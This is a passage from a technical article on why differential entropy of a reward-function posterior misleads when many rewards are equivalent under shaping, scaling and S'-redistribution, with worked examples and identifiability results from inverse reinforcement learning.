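# Measuring uncertainty over reward functions when many rewards are equivalent

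## Reward functions, shaping and why raw uncertainty can mislead

In reinforcement learning, a system learns to act by trying to maximize a numerical score, the reward. A designer can write down the scoring rule for a board game, but this is much harder for driving a car or treating a patient. For such tasks, researchers use reward learning, in which they infer the rule from what people do (demonstrations) or from which of two outcomes people say they prefer (comparisons). These data almost never single out one rule, so a Bayesian method keeps a probability distribution over the candidate rules. The width of that distribution seems like a natural measure of how much the system still has to learn about what people want.

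Two reward functions can differ in every value and still make exactly the same behaviour optimal. A very wide distribution over reward functions can therefore leave no doubt about what to do, while one that is much narrower by the usual measures can leave the one choice that matters close to 50/50.

### States, actions, return and policy

The usual formal setting is a Markov decision process. At each time step, the environment is in a state s, the agent picks an action a, and the environment moves to a next state s' with a probability that depends only on s and a. These probabilities make up the transition function. Another distribution gives the probability of starting in each state. The reward function R assigns a number R(s, a, s') to every transition, and a policy π assigns a probability to every action in every state.

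Following a policy produces a trajectory s0, a0, s1, a1, s2 and so on. Its return is the discounted sum of the rewards along it:

G = R(s0, a0, s1) + γ R(s1, a1, s2) + γ² R(s2, a2, s3) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A value below 1 makes later rewards count for less and, if rewards are bounded, keeps an infinite sum of them finite. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) model the end of a task, if it has one, as a terminal state, which the agent never leaves and where every reward is zero.

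A policy's expected return, J(π), is the average of G over the start state and the randomness in the policy and the environment. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher J. An agent needs J only to compare policies, so changing the values of J doesn't affect its behaviour as long as the order of the policies stays the same.

### How data become a reward posterior

Inferring a reward function from demonstrations goes by the name of inverse reinforcement learning. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave it a Bayesian form in 2007. One starts with a prior p(R), which says how plausible each reward function is before any data, and multiplies it by the likelihood, the probability of the observed behaviour if R were the true reward function:

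p(R | data) ∝ p(R) × p(data | R)

Rescaled so that the total probability is one, this is the reward posterior.

The likelihood depends on a model of the demonstrator. If the model assumed perfect rationality, a single mistake would give the true reward function a probability of zero, so it is common to assume instead that the demonstrator is noisily rational, taking good actions more often than bad ones. Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023), in *KD-BIRL*, give the earliest likelihood as proportional to exp(αQ*(s, a)), where α > 0 measures how close to optimal the demonstrator is. Dividing this expression by its sum over all actions in s gives the probability of each action, and Skalse and colleagues call the resulting policy Boltzmann-rational. The demonstrator acts almost at random when α is close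 to 0 and almost always takes the best action when α is very large.

Comparisons get similar treatment. In the standard model, which goes back to Bradley and Terry, the probability that a person prefers trajectory 1 to trajectory 2 is

1 / (1 + exp(−α(G1 − G2)))

where G1 and G2 are the two returns.

Both formulas depend only on differences, either between the Q* values of actions in the same state or between the returns of two trajectories. If two reward functions agree on all of those differences, Bayes' rule multiplies their probabilities by the same factor whatever the person does, so the ratio of their posterior probabilities stays at its prior value however many demonstrations are added. Consistent with this limit, Mandyam and colleagues prove that the posterior from their own method gathers, with more data, around the equivalence class of the true reward function, meaning the set of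 functions that count as the same, and not around the function itself.

Many researchers avoid computing a posterior over reward functions. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) describe the most popular alternative, which estimates a single reward function. They note that Bayesian methods had until then worked only in fairly simple environments, such as small, discrete decision processes. Estimating a single function takes less computation, but the result doesn't show which other reward functions also fit the data.

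### Potential shaping

Designers often add extra reward to guide a slow learner, but this can change which policy is best. The theory of equivalent rewards grew out of this problem. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives a small undiscounted example in which each step earns −1 and reaching the goal earns 100. The designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward followed by a step back now earns −1 + 3 − 1 = 1, so an agent that moves back and forth for long enough earns more than one that reaches the goal. Klassen also quotes a real case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a learning agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

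Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified the additions that avoid this defect. Choose any function Φ that gives a number to each state, called a potential, and replace R by

R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

In the undiscounted case, potential shaping adds a bonus for moving to a state of higher potential and an equal penalty for moving back, so it adds no net reward around a loop.

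**Theorem.** If γ < 1 and Φ is bounded, then every policy π satisfies J'(π) = J(π) − E[Φ(s0)], where J' is the expected return under R' and E[Φ(s0)] is the average potential of the start state.

**Proof.** Over the first T steps of a trajectory, the added rewards sum to

Σ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s0), with t running from 0 to T − 1.

Every potential in between appears twice, once with a plus sign when the agent enters the state and once with a minus sign when it leaves, and the discounts match. As T grows, γᵀΦ(s_T) goes to zero, so the return of the whole trajectory changes by −Φ(s0). Now average over trajectories. The environment picks the start state before the policy does anything, which means that the average of Φ(s0) is the same for every policy. ∎

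For tasks that end, Skalse and colleagues require Φ to be zero at terminal states, which removes the leftover term when the task ends. Under this requirement, the result also holds for γ = 1, provided every policy reaches a terminal state with probability one.

The theorem applies to all policies, not only optimal ones. Shaping changes J by the same amount for every policy, so it preserves the ranking of policies and the gap between any two. A policy whose value is within 0.01 of the best under R is also within 0.01 of the best under R'. Klassen derives this from the slightly stronger statement that shaping lowers both the value of every policy from any state s and the Q-value of every action in s by Φ(s).

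Under the Boltzmann-rational model, shaping multiplies exp(αQ*(s, a)) by exp(−αΦ(s)) for every action in s. This factor cancels in the normalization, so any set of demonstrations has the same likelihood under R and R'. When a person compares two complete trajectories from the same start state, shaping changes both returns by the same amount, so the comparison reveals nothing about Φ. But if the trajectories start in different states, or if the person sees only short clips that stop in different places, the shaping terms γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s0) differ. The person's answers then carry some information about the potential, even though it doesn't affect how policies rank.

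Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that potential shaping is the only addition to a reward function that preserves the optimal policies for all transition functions. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) restates the result: for any other addition, there is some reward function and some transition function for which no policy is optimal both before and after the addition. The addition may still be harmless in a particular environment.

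*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) shows that the converse still holds when much is known about the environment, so it does not depend on allowing all transition functions, including those that let an agent jump from any state to any other. For example, if one knows that the world is a grid without teleportation and is unsure only about where the walls are and how noisy the moves are, potential shaping is still the only safe addition, provided that wherever the permitted moves allow two different next states, two different actions could lead to them. When one knows the transition function exactly, further changes become harmless, such as moving reward between an action's possible next states while keeping its expected reward constant (S'-redistribution).

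### Positive scaling

Multiplying every reward by the same positive constant c multiplies every J by c, which also keeps the ranking of policies the same. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare this to stating a sum in dollars or in cents. In their example, four states with rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 give the same incentives as four states with rewards 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which are obtained by subtracting 1 from each original reward and dividing by 3. In an endless discounted process, the subtraction is a case of potential shaping, because a constant potential of k/(γ − 1) adds k to every reward.

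Scaling affects the posterior differently from shaping. Under the Boltzmann-rational model, doubling all rewards has the same effect as doubling α. If the analyst has fixed α in advance, the data provide evidence about the scale of the rewards, because very consistent choices suggest large differences in reward. If α is also unknown, the analyst cannot use the data to separate it from the reward scale.

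Amin and Singh call this harmless ambiguity representational. They contrast it with experimental ambiguity, where two reward functions fit the behaviour seen so far but would lead to different behaviour in some other environment, so a further experiment could tell them apart. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) likewise describes the ambiguity that remains after finding the right equivalence class as "merely representational and of no real consequence". If that is right, a good measure of uncertainty about rewards should respond only to experimental ambiguity, but the most familiar measure responds to both kinds.

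### Differential entropy

That measure is differential entropy, the continuous relative of the entropy that information theory uses for discrete outcomes. For a quantity x with probability density p(x), it is minus the expected log density:

h = −∫ p(x) ln p(x) dx

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For a uniform distribution over a region of volume V the formula gives ln V, so one can think of differential entropy as the logarithm of an effective volume. For a Gaussian with standard deviation σ it gives

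h = ½ ln(2πeσ²) = 1.419 + ln σ nats

and the entropies of independent quantities add up. Doubling a standard deviation adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Unlike the discrete version, differential entropy can be negative, and for a Gaussian it is so whenever σ is below about 0.24. The mean appears nowhere in the formula. (The "entropy" in maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning is something else, the randomness of a policy's actions.)

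*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses a measure of this type. It considers reward functions that are weighted sums of features of states and actions, and measures ambiguity by the volume of the set of weights compatible with the feedback. The logarithm of that volume is the differential entropy of a uniform belief over the set. In the paper's basic case, where the feedback is an optimal policy, any weight vector that satisfies the constraints still satisfies them when multiplied by 2 or by 200. Unless the vector's length is fixed, some of the volume therefore consists of scaled copies of the same preferences. The volume also includes any shaped copies that the features can express.

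### Three beliefs about one choice

A decision process with a single decision is enough to show how far raw entropy can go astray. From the start state the agent can take action 1, with reward r1, or action 2, with reward r2. Both lead to the same terminal state. Write

r1 = u + D/2 and r2 = u − D/2

so that u is the average of the two rewards and D is the advantage of action 1 over action 2. Shaping subtracts the potential of the start state from both rewards. It can move u to any value at all, and it cannot touch D. Which action is better depends only on the sign of D.

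We can compare three beliefs about these rewards. In each, u and D are independent Gaussians with means 0 and 1, so the best guess is always that action 1 is better by one point. Only the standard deviations of u and D differ between the beliefs.

| Belief | Standard deviation of u | Standard deviation of D | Raw entropy (nats) | Probability that action 1 is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.1 | 2.84 | about 1 |
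| B | 0.1 | 10 | 2.84 | 0.54 |
| C | 0.01 | 10 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

Belief A settles the choice, because its mean for D lies ten standard deviations above zero and the chance that action 2 is really better is negligible. In B and C the mean lies only a tenth of a standard deviation above zero. Yet A and B have the same raw entropy, because u contributes 3.72 nats and D contributes −0.88 nats in A, and these figures are swapped in B. C is no use for choosing, but by this measure it is 2.30 nats more certain than A. Computing the entropies from r1 and r2 instead of u and D gives the same figures, though other choices of parameters would change them. Variance is misleading too. The variances of r1 and r2 add up to about 200 in A and about 50 in B and C, so A looks the most uncertain even though it is the only belief that settles the choice.

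A system that learns from comparisons should end up with roughly Belief A. Suppose it starts with standard deviations of 10 for both u and D, a raw entropy of 7.44 nats, and repeatedly asks a person which action is better. The probability of each answer is 1 / (1 + exp(−αD)), which doesn't depend on u. If α is 1 and the true D is 1, about 500 answers reduce the standard deviation of D to 0.1 (the posterior for D is then only approximately Gaussian). The standard deviation of u remains 10, so u still contributes 3.72 nats to the raw entropy, however many questions the system asks.

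If the designer had told this system to stop asking questions once its raw entropy fell below 1 nat, it would keep asking in belief A, where the answers could no longer change its decision. In belief C it would stop and act on odds of 54 to 46. A rule that picks the question that lowers raw entropy most has a similar flaw. Going from B to C means learning u ten times more precisely, perhaps by asking for absolute ratings. This lowers the entropy by ln 10, or 2.30 nats, but the probability that action 1 is better stays at 0.54. Narrowing u further would lower the entropy without limit and still not change that probability.

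The average, u, drops out here only because both actions share it. It matters if the agent has a third action, such as declining the task, that leads to the same terminal state with a reward known to be exactly zero. In belief A, r1 has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 10, so the probability that action 1 beats declining is only 0.52. Fixing the third reward at zero also removes the freedom to shape, since any nonzero potential at the start state would change a reward whose value is certain. An agent with belief A is therefore almost certain which of the two original actions is better but has almost no information about whether to take either.

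## Which reward functions should count as the same

In the example of the two actions, the average u did not matter until the agent could also decline the task. So whether a difference between two reward functions matters depends on how the designer wants to use them. Whether the difference can be learned from the data is a separate question. Someone who watches a driver may be unable to tell whether she dislikes braking hard or the jolt that follows. An agent that will drive the same car can ignore this difference, but it matters if the agent will drive a car that brakes without a jolt.

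Skalse and colleagues describe both questions with the same mathematics. They treat a data source as a function f, which maps each reward function to the data it would generate in unlimited supply. They treat a use as a function g, which maps each reward function to whatever the designer wants to compute from it, such as an optimal policy. Both f and g sort reward functions into equivalence classes, because two reward functions belong together if the output is the same. The data are sufficient for the use if, for all pairs of reward functions,

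f(R1) = f(R2) implies g(R1) = g(R2)

Every class of f must lie inside a class of g. If one class of f contains members of two classes of g, some uncertainty that matters will remain no matter how much data we have.

A designer who wants to know how much uncertainty is left should therefore merge reward functions according to g. Merging them according to f would treat the uncertainty between members of a class of f as resolved, even though no further data of the same kind could resolve it.

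### Moving reward between next states

Besides shaping and positive scaling, we need the transformation that the previous section mentioned only in passing, S'-redistribution. Two reward functions differ by S'-redistribution if, for every state s and action a,

E[R1(s, a, S')] = E[R2(s, a, S')]

where S' is the random next state. Suppose an action leads to state x or state y with equal chance. One reward function pays 1 for reaching x and 0 for reaching y, which we can write as (1, 0), and another pays (0, 1). Both pay 0.5 on average. A policy's expected return depends on the rewards only through such averages, so every policy has the same J under both functions.

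S'-redistribution also includes any change to the reward of a transition that has probability zero. Unlike positive scaling, it depends on the transition function, so two reward functions can differ by S'-redistribution in one environment but not in another.

### What each kind of data leaves open

**Optimal demonstrations.** Suppose the designer sees an optimal policy that takes every optimal action with some positive probability. She learns which actions are optimal in each state and nothing else. To construct a reward function that fits, she can choose any number ψ(s) for each state, to serve as its optimal value, and then choose rewards such that

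E[R(s, a, S') + γψ(S')] ≤ ψ(s)

with equality for the optimal actions and strict inequality for all others. Skalse and colleagues prove that this recipe produces all the reward functions that fit, and they call the changes it allows optimality-preserving transformations. The size of the shortfall is free, so an action that is almost as good as the best one and an action that would be a disaster look the same in the data.

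Even this assumes a cooperative demonstrator. If two actions are equally good and the demonstrator always takes the same one, the designer can't tell whether the other is equally good or worse. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that such demonstrations do not even settle which policies are optimal. As an extreme case, Amin and Singh point to the reward function that is zero everywhere. It makes every policy optimal, so optimal behaviour can't rule it out, no matter how many environments the designer observes. If the designer sees trajectories instead of the policy itself, she also learns nothing direct about states that the demonstrator never visits.

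**Noisily rational demonstrations.** The mistakes of a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator are informative, because the frequency of each one depends on its cost. To see how much they reveal, define the advantage A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s), where V*(s) is the optimal value of state s. It is zero for the best action and negative for worse ones. If the designer knows the rationality coefficient α, she can compute every advantage from the action probabilities:

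A*(s, a) = (1/α) ln[π(a|s) / π(best action|s)]

The definition of Q* then gives the expected reward of each action:

E[R(s, a, S')] = A*(s, a) + V*(s) − γE[V*(S')]

The demonstrations determine A* but not V*, and any choice of V* gives a reward function that fits them. Replacing V* by V* − Φ adds γE[Φ(S')] − Φ(s) to the right-hand side, which is potential shaping. The left-hand side contains only the reward's average over next states, so S'-redistribution is also allowed. Skalse and colleagues prove that the demonstrations leave no other freedom in the reward function.

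The other common model of a noisy demonstrator uses the maximum causal entropy policy, also known as the soft-optimal policy. It maximizes the expected return plus a bonus for randomness, equal to 1/α times the entropy of the action choice at each step. Its action values, unlike those of the Boltzmann-rational policy, account for the randomness of its own future actions. The two policies usually differ, but Skalse and colleagues show that they leave exactly the same ambiguity about the reward function.

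*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) describes the soft-optimal case simply. Suppose that α = 1 and the demonstrator gives every action a positive probability. Then the reward function r(s, a) = ln π(a|s) makes the observed policy soft-optimal, and every other reward function on states and actions that does so is a shaped version of it. For example, if a demonstrator takes two actions with probabilities 0.73 and 0.27, their rewards under ln π are −0.31 and −1.31. The demonstrator's true rewards may be very different numbers, but in a one-step task they also differ by 1. For longer tasks, the paper proves that the difference in value between any two policies is the same under ln π as under the true reward function, as long as the environment and the discount factor stay the same. A designer who only wants to compare policies under those conditions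 can therefore use ln π without recovering the true reward function.

Suppose a person compares complete trajectories from the start of the task, and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with a known α. The designer can then compute the difference in return between any two trajectories from the choice frequencies. Skalse and colleagues show that these differences leave two things undetermined: the rewards of transitions that the agent can never reach, and shaping by potentials that have the same value in every start state.

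S'-redistribution is mostly missing from this list. A demonstrator who takes a risky action doesn't choose between x and y, but a person comparing a trajectory through x with one through y does. Comparisons can therefore distinguish the reward function (1, 0) from (0, 1), which no demonstration in that environment can do. If the person also compares fragments of any length, including a single transition against an empty fragment, the data determine the reward of every possible transition.

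Removing the noise makes comparisons less informative. If the person always picks the trajectory with the higher return, the data show the order of the returns but not the size of the differences. For example, in a one-step task, a safe action might give a reward of 2, while a gamble gives either 0 or 5 with equal chance. A second reward function is the same except that the gamble gives 0 or 3. Both functions put the outcomes in the same order, so noiseless comparisons between outcomes can't tell them apart. But the gamble is worth 2.5 on average under the first function and 1.5 under the second, so it is the best action only under the first. Skalse and colleagues show that, in the worst case, noiseless comparisons of fragments leave open any change to the rewards that keeps their order and keeps zero at zero.

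The table summarizes these results for a fixed environment, unlimited data and, where there is noise, a known α.

| Data | What stays open | Enough to rank all policies? | Enough to find the optimal policies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy, showing all optimal actions | All optimality-preserving transformations | No, except in trivial cases | Yes |
| Boltzmann-rational or soft-optimal policy | Shaping and S'-redistribution | Yes | Yes |
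| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Shaping with equal potential at all start states; rewards of unreachable transitions | Yes | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of all fragments | Rewards of impossible transitions | Yes | Yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of all fragments | At least scale and rewards of impossible transitions, sometimes much more | Not in every environment | Not in every environment |

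### What each use needs

The least demanding use in the table is finding an optimal policy, for which any optimality-preserving transformation is harmless. If an agent has one decision with three actions, rewards of (3, 2, 0) and (3, 0, 2) both make the first action optimal, so uncertainty about which reward is correct doesn't matter. It does matter if the first action might become unavailable, or if the learning algorithm might return the second-best policy. Skalse and colleagues suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the ordering of all policies, because practical algorithms often aren't guaranteed to find the best one.

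They did not determine which transformations preserve the ordering. Skalse and Abate identify exactly which ones do, and this section uses their result for environments where the agent can reach every state.

**Theorem.** For a fixed transition function and discount factor, two reward functions rank all policies in the same order if and only if they differ by some combination of potential shaping, S'-redistribution and positive scaling.

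**Why it holds.** We already know that the three transformations preserve the ordering. For the converse, write J(π) as a sum over transitions, in which each reward has a weight equal to the discounted expected number of times that π makes the transition. J is then a linear function of these weights, and the weights of all policies together form a convex set. If two linear functions rank the points of a convex set in the same order, one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, so J2 = cJ1 + k for some c > 0. Under the reward function R2 − cR1, every policy therefore has the same expected return k. That makes every policy optimal, including one that takes every action everywhere, so all advantages are zero. Putting A* = 0 into the formula for the expected reward leaves

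E[R2(s, a, S') − cR1(s, a, S')] = V*(s) − γE[V*(S')]

which is shaping with the potential Φ = −V*, up to S'-redistribution. ∎

A third use is to compute a soft-optimal policy, such as to predict what a noisy person will do next. Scale matters here because scaling up the reward makes the policy less random. Two reward functions have the same soft-optimal policy exactly when they differ by shaping and S'-redistribution. The classes for this use are therefore subsets of those for ranking policies, which are subsets of those for finding optimal policies. Anyone who reports that a posterior has become narrow should say which classes they mean, since a posterior can be certain about the optimal policy but uncertain about the policy ranking and the soft-optimal policy.

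### Counting the dimensions

The theorem lets us count how many of the stored numbers matter, for example in an environment with n states, m actions, no terminal states, and a discount factor below 1.

A reward function on transitions has n²m raw parameters, one for each combination of state, action and next state. After merging functions that differ by S'-redistribution, only the nm expected rewards remain. Shaping then removes n more dimensions, one for the potential of each state. It removes the full n because no nonzero potential leaves all the expected rewards unchanged. Such a potential would have to satisfy Φ(s) = γE[Φ(S')] in every state, and where |Φ| is largest it can't equal γ times an average of values that are no larger. This leaves

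nm − n = n(m − 1)

dimensions. The same number comes out if we count the free action probabilities of a policy, m − 1 in each of n states. That fits a remark by Skalse and Abate that every policy with only positive probabilities is the Boltzmann-rational policy of some reward function. Positive scaling removes one more dimension.

| What one merges | Dimensions | 32 states, 4 actions |
|---|---|---|
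| Nothing | n²m | 4,096 |
| S'-redistribution | nm | 128 |
| S'-redistribution and shaping | n(m − 1) | 96 |
| S'-redistribution, shaping and positive scaling | n(m − 1) − 1 | 95 |

Of the 4,096 raw dimensions, 4,001 have no effect on how policies rank. S'-redistribution accounts for 3,968 of these, and a designer can remove them by storing one reward per state and action, which leaves 128 parameters. This doesn't remove any of the 32 dimensions of shaping. Adding γΦ(s') − Φ(s) generally makes the reward depend on the next state, but as Skalse and Abate point out, averaging the shaped reward over the next state gives another reward on states and actions.

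The count doesn't apply when we merge reward functions that have the same optimal policies. With 4 actions, there are 15 possible sets of optimal actions in each state, so 32 states give 15³² classes. That number is huge but finite, so a belief over these classes is a discrete distribution.

Most practical reward models have features or neural network weights as parameters, so the number of harmless dimensions depends on what the model can express. A weighted sum of a few features may be unable to represent any shaping. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) study such weighted sums for soft-optimal policies in tasks of fixed length. They prove that the squared error in the learned weights, scaled in each direction by the curvature of the training loss, falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of demonstrated trajectories. If moving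 the weights in some direction leaves the soft-optimal policy unchanged, the loss is flat in that direction, and the guarantee doesn't cover errors along it. The curvature therefore shows how many dimensions are harmless in a feature model, at least near the best-fitting weights, as the dimension count does for a table of rewards. The paper also extends the identifiability results to continuous states and actions, where rewards can't be listed in a table.

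### When the environment or the discount factor changes

All these classes are defined for one transition function and one discount factor. If the agent will act under different ones, merging the rewards in a class can hide uncertainty that would have been visible in the raw parameters.

In the earlier example, an action leads to x or y with equal chance in training. The reward functions (1, 0) and (0, 1) both average 0.5, so they belong to the same class. If the action leads to x 90% of the time in deployment, the averages become 0.9 and 0.1. Compared with a safe action worth 0.5 under both functions, the risky action is then 0.4 better under the first and 0.4 worse under the second. A designer who gives each function a probability of one half, and merges them because they were equivalent in training, will report no uncertainty. But whichever action her agent takes in deployment, it has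 a 50% chance of being wrong and an expected regret of 0.2.

The change in the environment doesn't have to be this large. Consider reward functions that pay 0.5 + k for reaching x and 0.5 − k for reaching y. In training, where x and y are equally likely, the average reward is 0.5 for every k. If x becomes just 51% likely, the average is 0.5 + 0.02k, which is 2.5 for k = 100 and −1.5 for k = −100. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if an action's transition probabilities differ between the two environments, then for any number, some reward function in the training class gives the action that expected reward in the new environment. According to Skalse and Abate, a difference in a single state is enough for some members of a training class to rank policies as differently as any two reward functions can.

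These are worst cases over all reward functions, and a prior can make them much less severe. If the designer knows that all rewards lie between 0 and 1, then k lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and the averages with x at 51% lie between 0.49 and 0.51. With x at 90%, they still range from 0.1 to 0.9. So a designer who has a posterior should evaluate it under the transition function she expects in deployment, rather than assume the worst or assume that nothing changes because the rewards were equivalent in training.

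Storing one reward per state and action would rule out S'-redistribution, because there would be no separate rewards for different next states to shift between. But this only helps if the true reward doesn't depend on the next state. In the example, such a model would store 0.5 for the risky action and predict 0.5 in deployment with no uncertainty, when the true value is either 0.9 or 0.1.

A change in the discount factor causes the same problem through shaping. Suppose an agent can either start a two-step project or take an immediate reward of 7. For the project, reward function A gives 0 on the first step and 10 on the second, while reward function B gives 9 on the first step and 0 on the second. They differ by shaping with γ = 0.9, using a potential of 10 in the state between the two steps and zero elsewhere. At that discount factor the project is worth 9 under both, so starting it is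 optimal under both. With γ = 0.5, the project is worth 5 under A and still 9 under B, so starting it is optimal only under B. Skalse and Abate prove that data that can't distinguish reward functions that differ by shaping can't guarantee the right optimal policies under any other discount factor, however close, unless the agent's actions never affect its next state.

Economists often deal with the freedom to shape by fixing some rewards in advance, for example by setting the reward for doing nothing to zero in every state. The 2025 paper on classification and regression generalizes this to fixing any weighted average of the rewards in each state, and proves that such a rule selects exactly one member of each shaping class. Whether the selected reward can be trusted under a new discount factor depends on why the designer chose the rule. In the example, setting the reward of the second step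 to zero selects B, and setting it to 10 selects A. If the designer knows that the second step has zero reward, she knows something about the person that she couldn't have learned from the demonstrations. If she picked zero for convenience, the prediction that the project is worth 9 at γ = 0.5 results from her convention.

Demonstrations from more environments are a better remedy. If the designer watches the person choose between the risky and the safe action in an environment where x is 90% likely, she can tell (1, 0) from (0, 1). Amin and Singh consider the limiting case, in which two reward functions that depend only on the state must have the same optimal policies in every environment and for every discount factor. The two functions can then differ only by positive scaling and an added constant. For most purposes this is stricter than necessary. A designer who knows the environments in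 which she will use the reward function can count two functions as the same if they rank policies the same way in each of those environments.

### When scale carries meaning

There are at least three situations in which one shouldn't discard the scale of the rewards.

The scale of a reward function matters for predicting a person's choices when the rationality coefficient α is known. With α = 1, a noisily rational person picks the better of two actions 73% of the time if its reward is higher by 1, and 88% of the time if it is higher by 2. If the analyst assumes the wrong α, the learned rewards are too large or too small by a constant factor. This error doesn't change the ranking of policies, but it distorts comparisons of how strong different people's preferences are.

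Skalse and Abate prove that a noisy demonstrator's behavior almost inevitably reveals something about the scale of its reward function. Suppose the demonstrator's policy changes continuously with the reward function but doesn't depend on its scale. Multiplying any reward function by smaller and smaller positive constants then leaves the policy unchanged, but by continuity the policy must also approach the policy for a reward of zero. The demonstrator would therefore behave identically under all reward functions, and its demonstrations would be useless for inferring which one it has.

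Scale also matters when the agent compares a learned reward with a cost in fixed units. Suppose the electricity for a task costs 3 units and the learned reward for finishing it is either 2 or 4. These two reward functions differ only in scale, but the agent should do the task only if the reward is 4. The same holds for a system that decides whether another question is worth a person's time. If the designer divides every reward function by its size before measuring uncertainty, the measure will omit this uncertainty even though it still affects the decision.

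Finally, scale matters when the designer adds several learned objectives together. Suppose one route scores 2 for speed and 0 for safety, and another scores 0 for speed and 1 for safety. The first route has the higher total, 2 to 1. If we triple the safety reward, the second route has the higher total, 3 to 2, although the ranking of routes by safety alone hasn't changed. Only scaling both objectives by the same constant is harmless. Shaping is less of a problem, because shaping each objective separately shapes the sum, with a potential equal to the sum of the two potentials. In the environment with 32 states and 4 actions, a designer who wants to be able to reweight two objectives later therefore has 2 × 96 − 1 = 191 dimensions that matter. Standardizing each objective separately would leave 190, because it removes the relative scale of speed and safety.

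## Differential entropy and the choice of reward parameters

A designer who decides to keep the scale of the rewards still has to choose a unit for it. Differential entropy, the expected value of −ln p, depends on that unit and on which parameters she uses to describe a reward function, even when the descriptions are exactly equivalent. Unlike the problem in the previous sections, this one arises even when no two parameter settings stand for equivalent rewards, so merging equivalent rewards doesn't remove it.

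### The change-of-variables rule

Suppose one designer describes each reward function by a number x, and a colleague with the same beliefs describes it by y = g(x), where g is smooth and one-to-one. A small interval of width dx in the first description has width |g'(x)| dx in the second. Both people give it the same probability, so

p_Y(y) |g'(x)| dx = p_X(x) dx, and therefore p_Y(y) = p_X(x) / |g'(x)|

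Taking minus the logarithm of both sides and averaging gives the rule in the form found in TU Berlin's *Differential Entropy*, a chapter of an online textbook:

h(Y) = h(X) + E[ln |g'(X)|]

With several parameters, the interval becomes a small box. The slope becomes the determinant of the Jacobian J, the matrix of partial derivatives of the new parameters with respect to the old ones. Its absolute value is the factor by which the change of description multiplies the volume of the box:

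h(Y) = h(X) + E[ln |det J(X)|]

Stating rewards in cents instead of dollars multiplies each coordinate by 100, which raises the differential entropy by ln 100, or 4.61 nats, per coordinate. In the environment with 32 states and 4 actions, storing one reward per state and action gives 128 coordinates, so the change of units adds 589 nats without changing anyone's beliefs.

This makes any fixed entropy threshold arbitrary. In the two-action example, the raw joint entropy of u and D started at 7.44 nats, and the system was set to stop asking questions once it fell below 1 nat. If the rewards were in dollars and a programmer converted them to thousands of dollars, the entropy would fall by 6.91 nats per coordinate, to −6.37 nats, so the system would ask no questions.

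The same rule can give negative values. A uniform belief over an interval half a dollar wide has an entropy of ln 0.5, or −0.69 nats, when measured in dollars, and ln 50, or 3.91 nats, when measured in cents. Zero is the entropy of a uniform belief over a region of volume 1 in the units used, while certainty corresponds to minus infinity.

When the change of description is linear, det J is the same everywhere, so the entropy of every belief changes by the same amount and comparisons between beliefs are unaffected. In the two-action example, the change from u and D to r1 and r2 has a determinant of absolute value 1, which is why both descriptions gave the same entropies. If we had used the total r1 + r2 instead of the average u, the entropies of all three beliefs would have been ln 2 higher.

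### Nonlinear changes can reverse a comparison

Suppose a reward function has a single unknown weight w between 0 and 1, say the weight on passenger comfort. Belief P is uniform on (0, 0.5) and belief Q is uniform on (0.6, 1). Their entropies are ln 0.5 = −0.69 and ln 0.4 = −0.92, so P is more uncertain.

We can also describe the same reward functions by w² instead of w. The slope of w² is 2w, so we add the average of ln(2w) to each entropy. Under P, 2w is uniform on (0, 1), so this average is −1, and under Q it is 0.46. The entropies become −1.69 for P and −0.46 for Q, which makes Q the more uncertain. Squaring compresses the scale below w = 0.5, where all of P lies, and stretches it above 0.5, where all of Q lies.

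Programs also often store the logarithm of a weight that has to be positive, and this gives a third pair of figures.

| Parameter | Entropy of P (nats) | Entropy of Q (nats) | More uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | −0.69 | −0.92 | P |
| w² | −1.69 | −0.46 | Q |
| ln w | 1.00 | −0.68 | P |

One doesn't need to go as far as squaring. Raising w to any power above about 1.15 is enough to reverse the order.

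The same is true of any two different beliefs, not just P and Q, that both have positive density over the same interval. Suppose we describe each value of w by the probability, under the first belief, that the weight is smaller. In these coordinates the first belief is uniform on (0, 1), so its entropy is zero. The uniform belief has higher entropy than any other belief on (0, 1), so the second belief's entropy is negative. If we build the coordinates from the second belief instead, the order reverses.

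Nonlinear changes of parameters also arise naturally in reinforcement learning, for example in going from rewards to optimal action values Q*. Suppose an agent can stay in a state, collecting a reward each time, or leave and end the task. The discount factor is 0.9, and the reward for leaving is uniform on (0, 1). In one belief, the reward for staying is uniform on (1, 1.5), so staying forever is certainly best. In the other, it is uniform on (−2, −1), so leaving at once is certainly best. In terms of rewards, the entropies are −0.69 and 0, so the second belief is more uncertain. In terms of Q*, the first entropy rises by ln 10 to 1.61, because an agent that stays forever collects the staying reward at every step, which makes the value of staying ten times the reward. The second entropy remains 0, because an agent that leaves at its next chance collects the staying reward only once. The first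 belief is now more uncertain, even though rewards and Q* values determine each other exactly in this problem and so contain the same information.

### Counting reward functions

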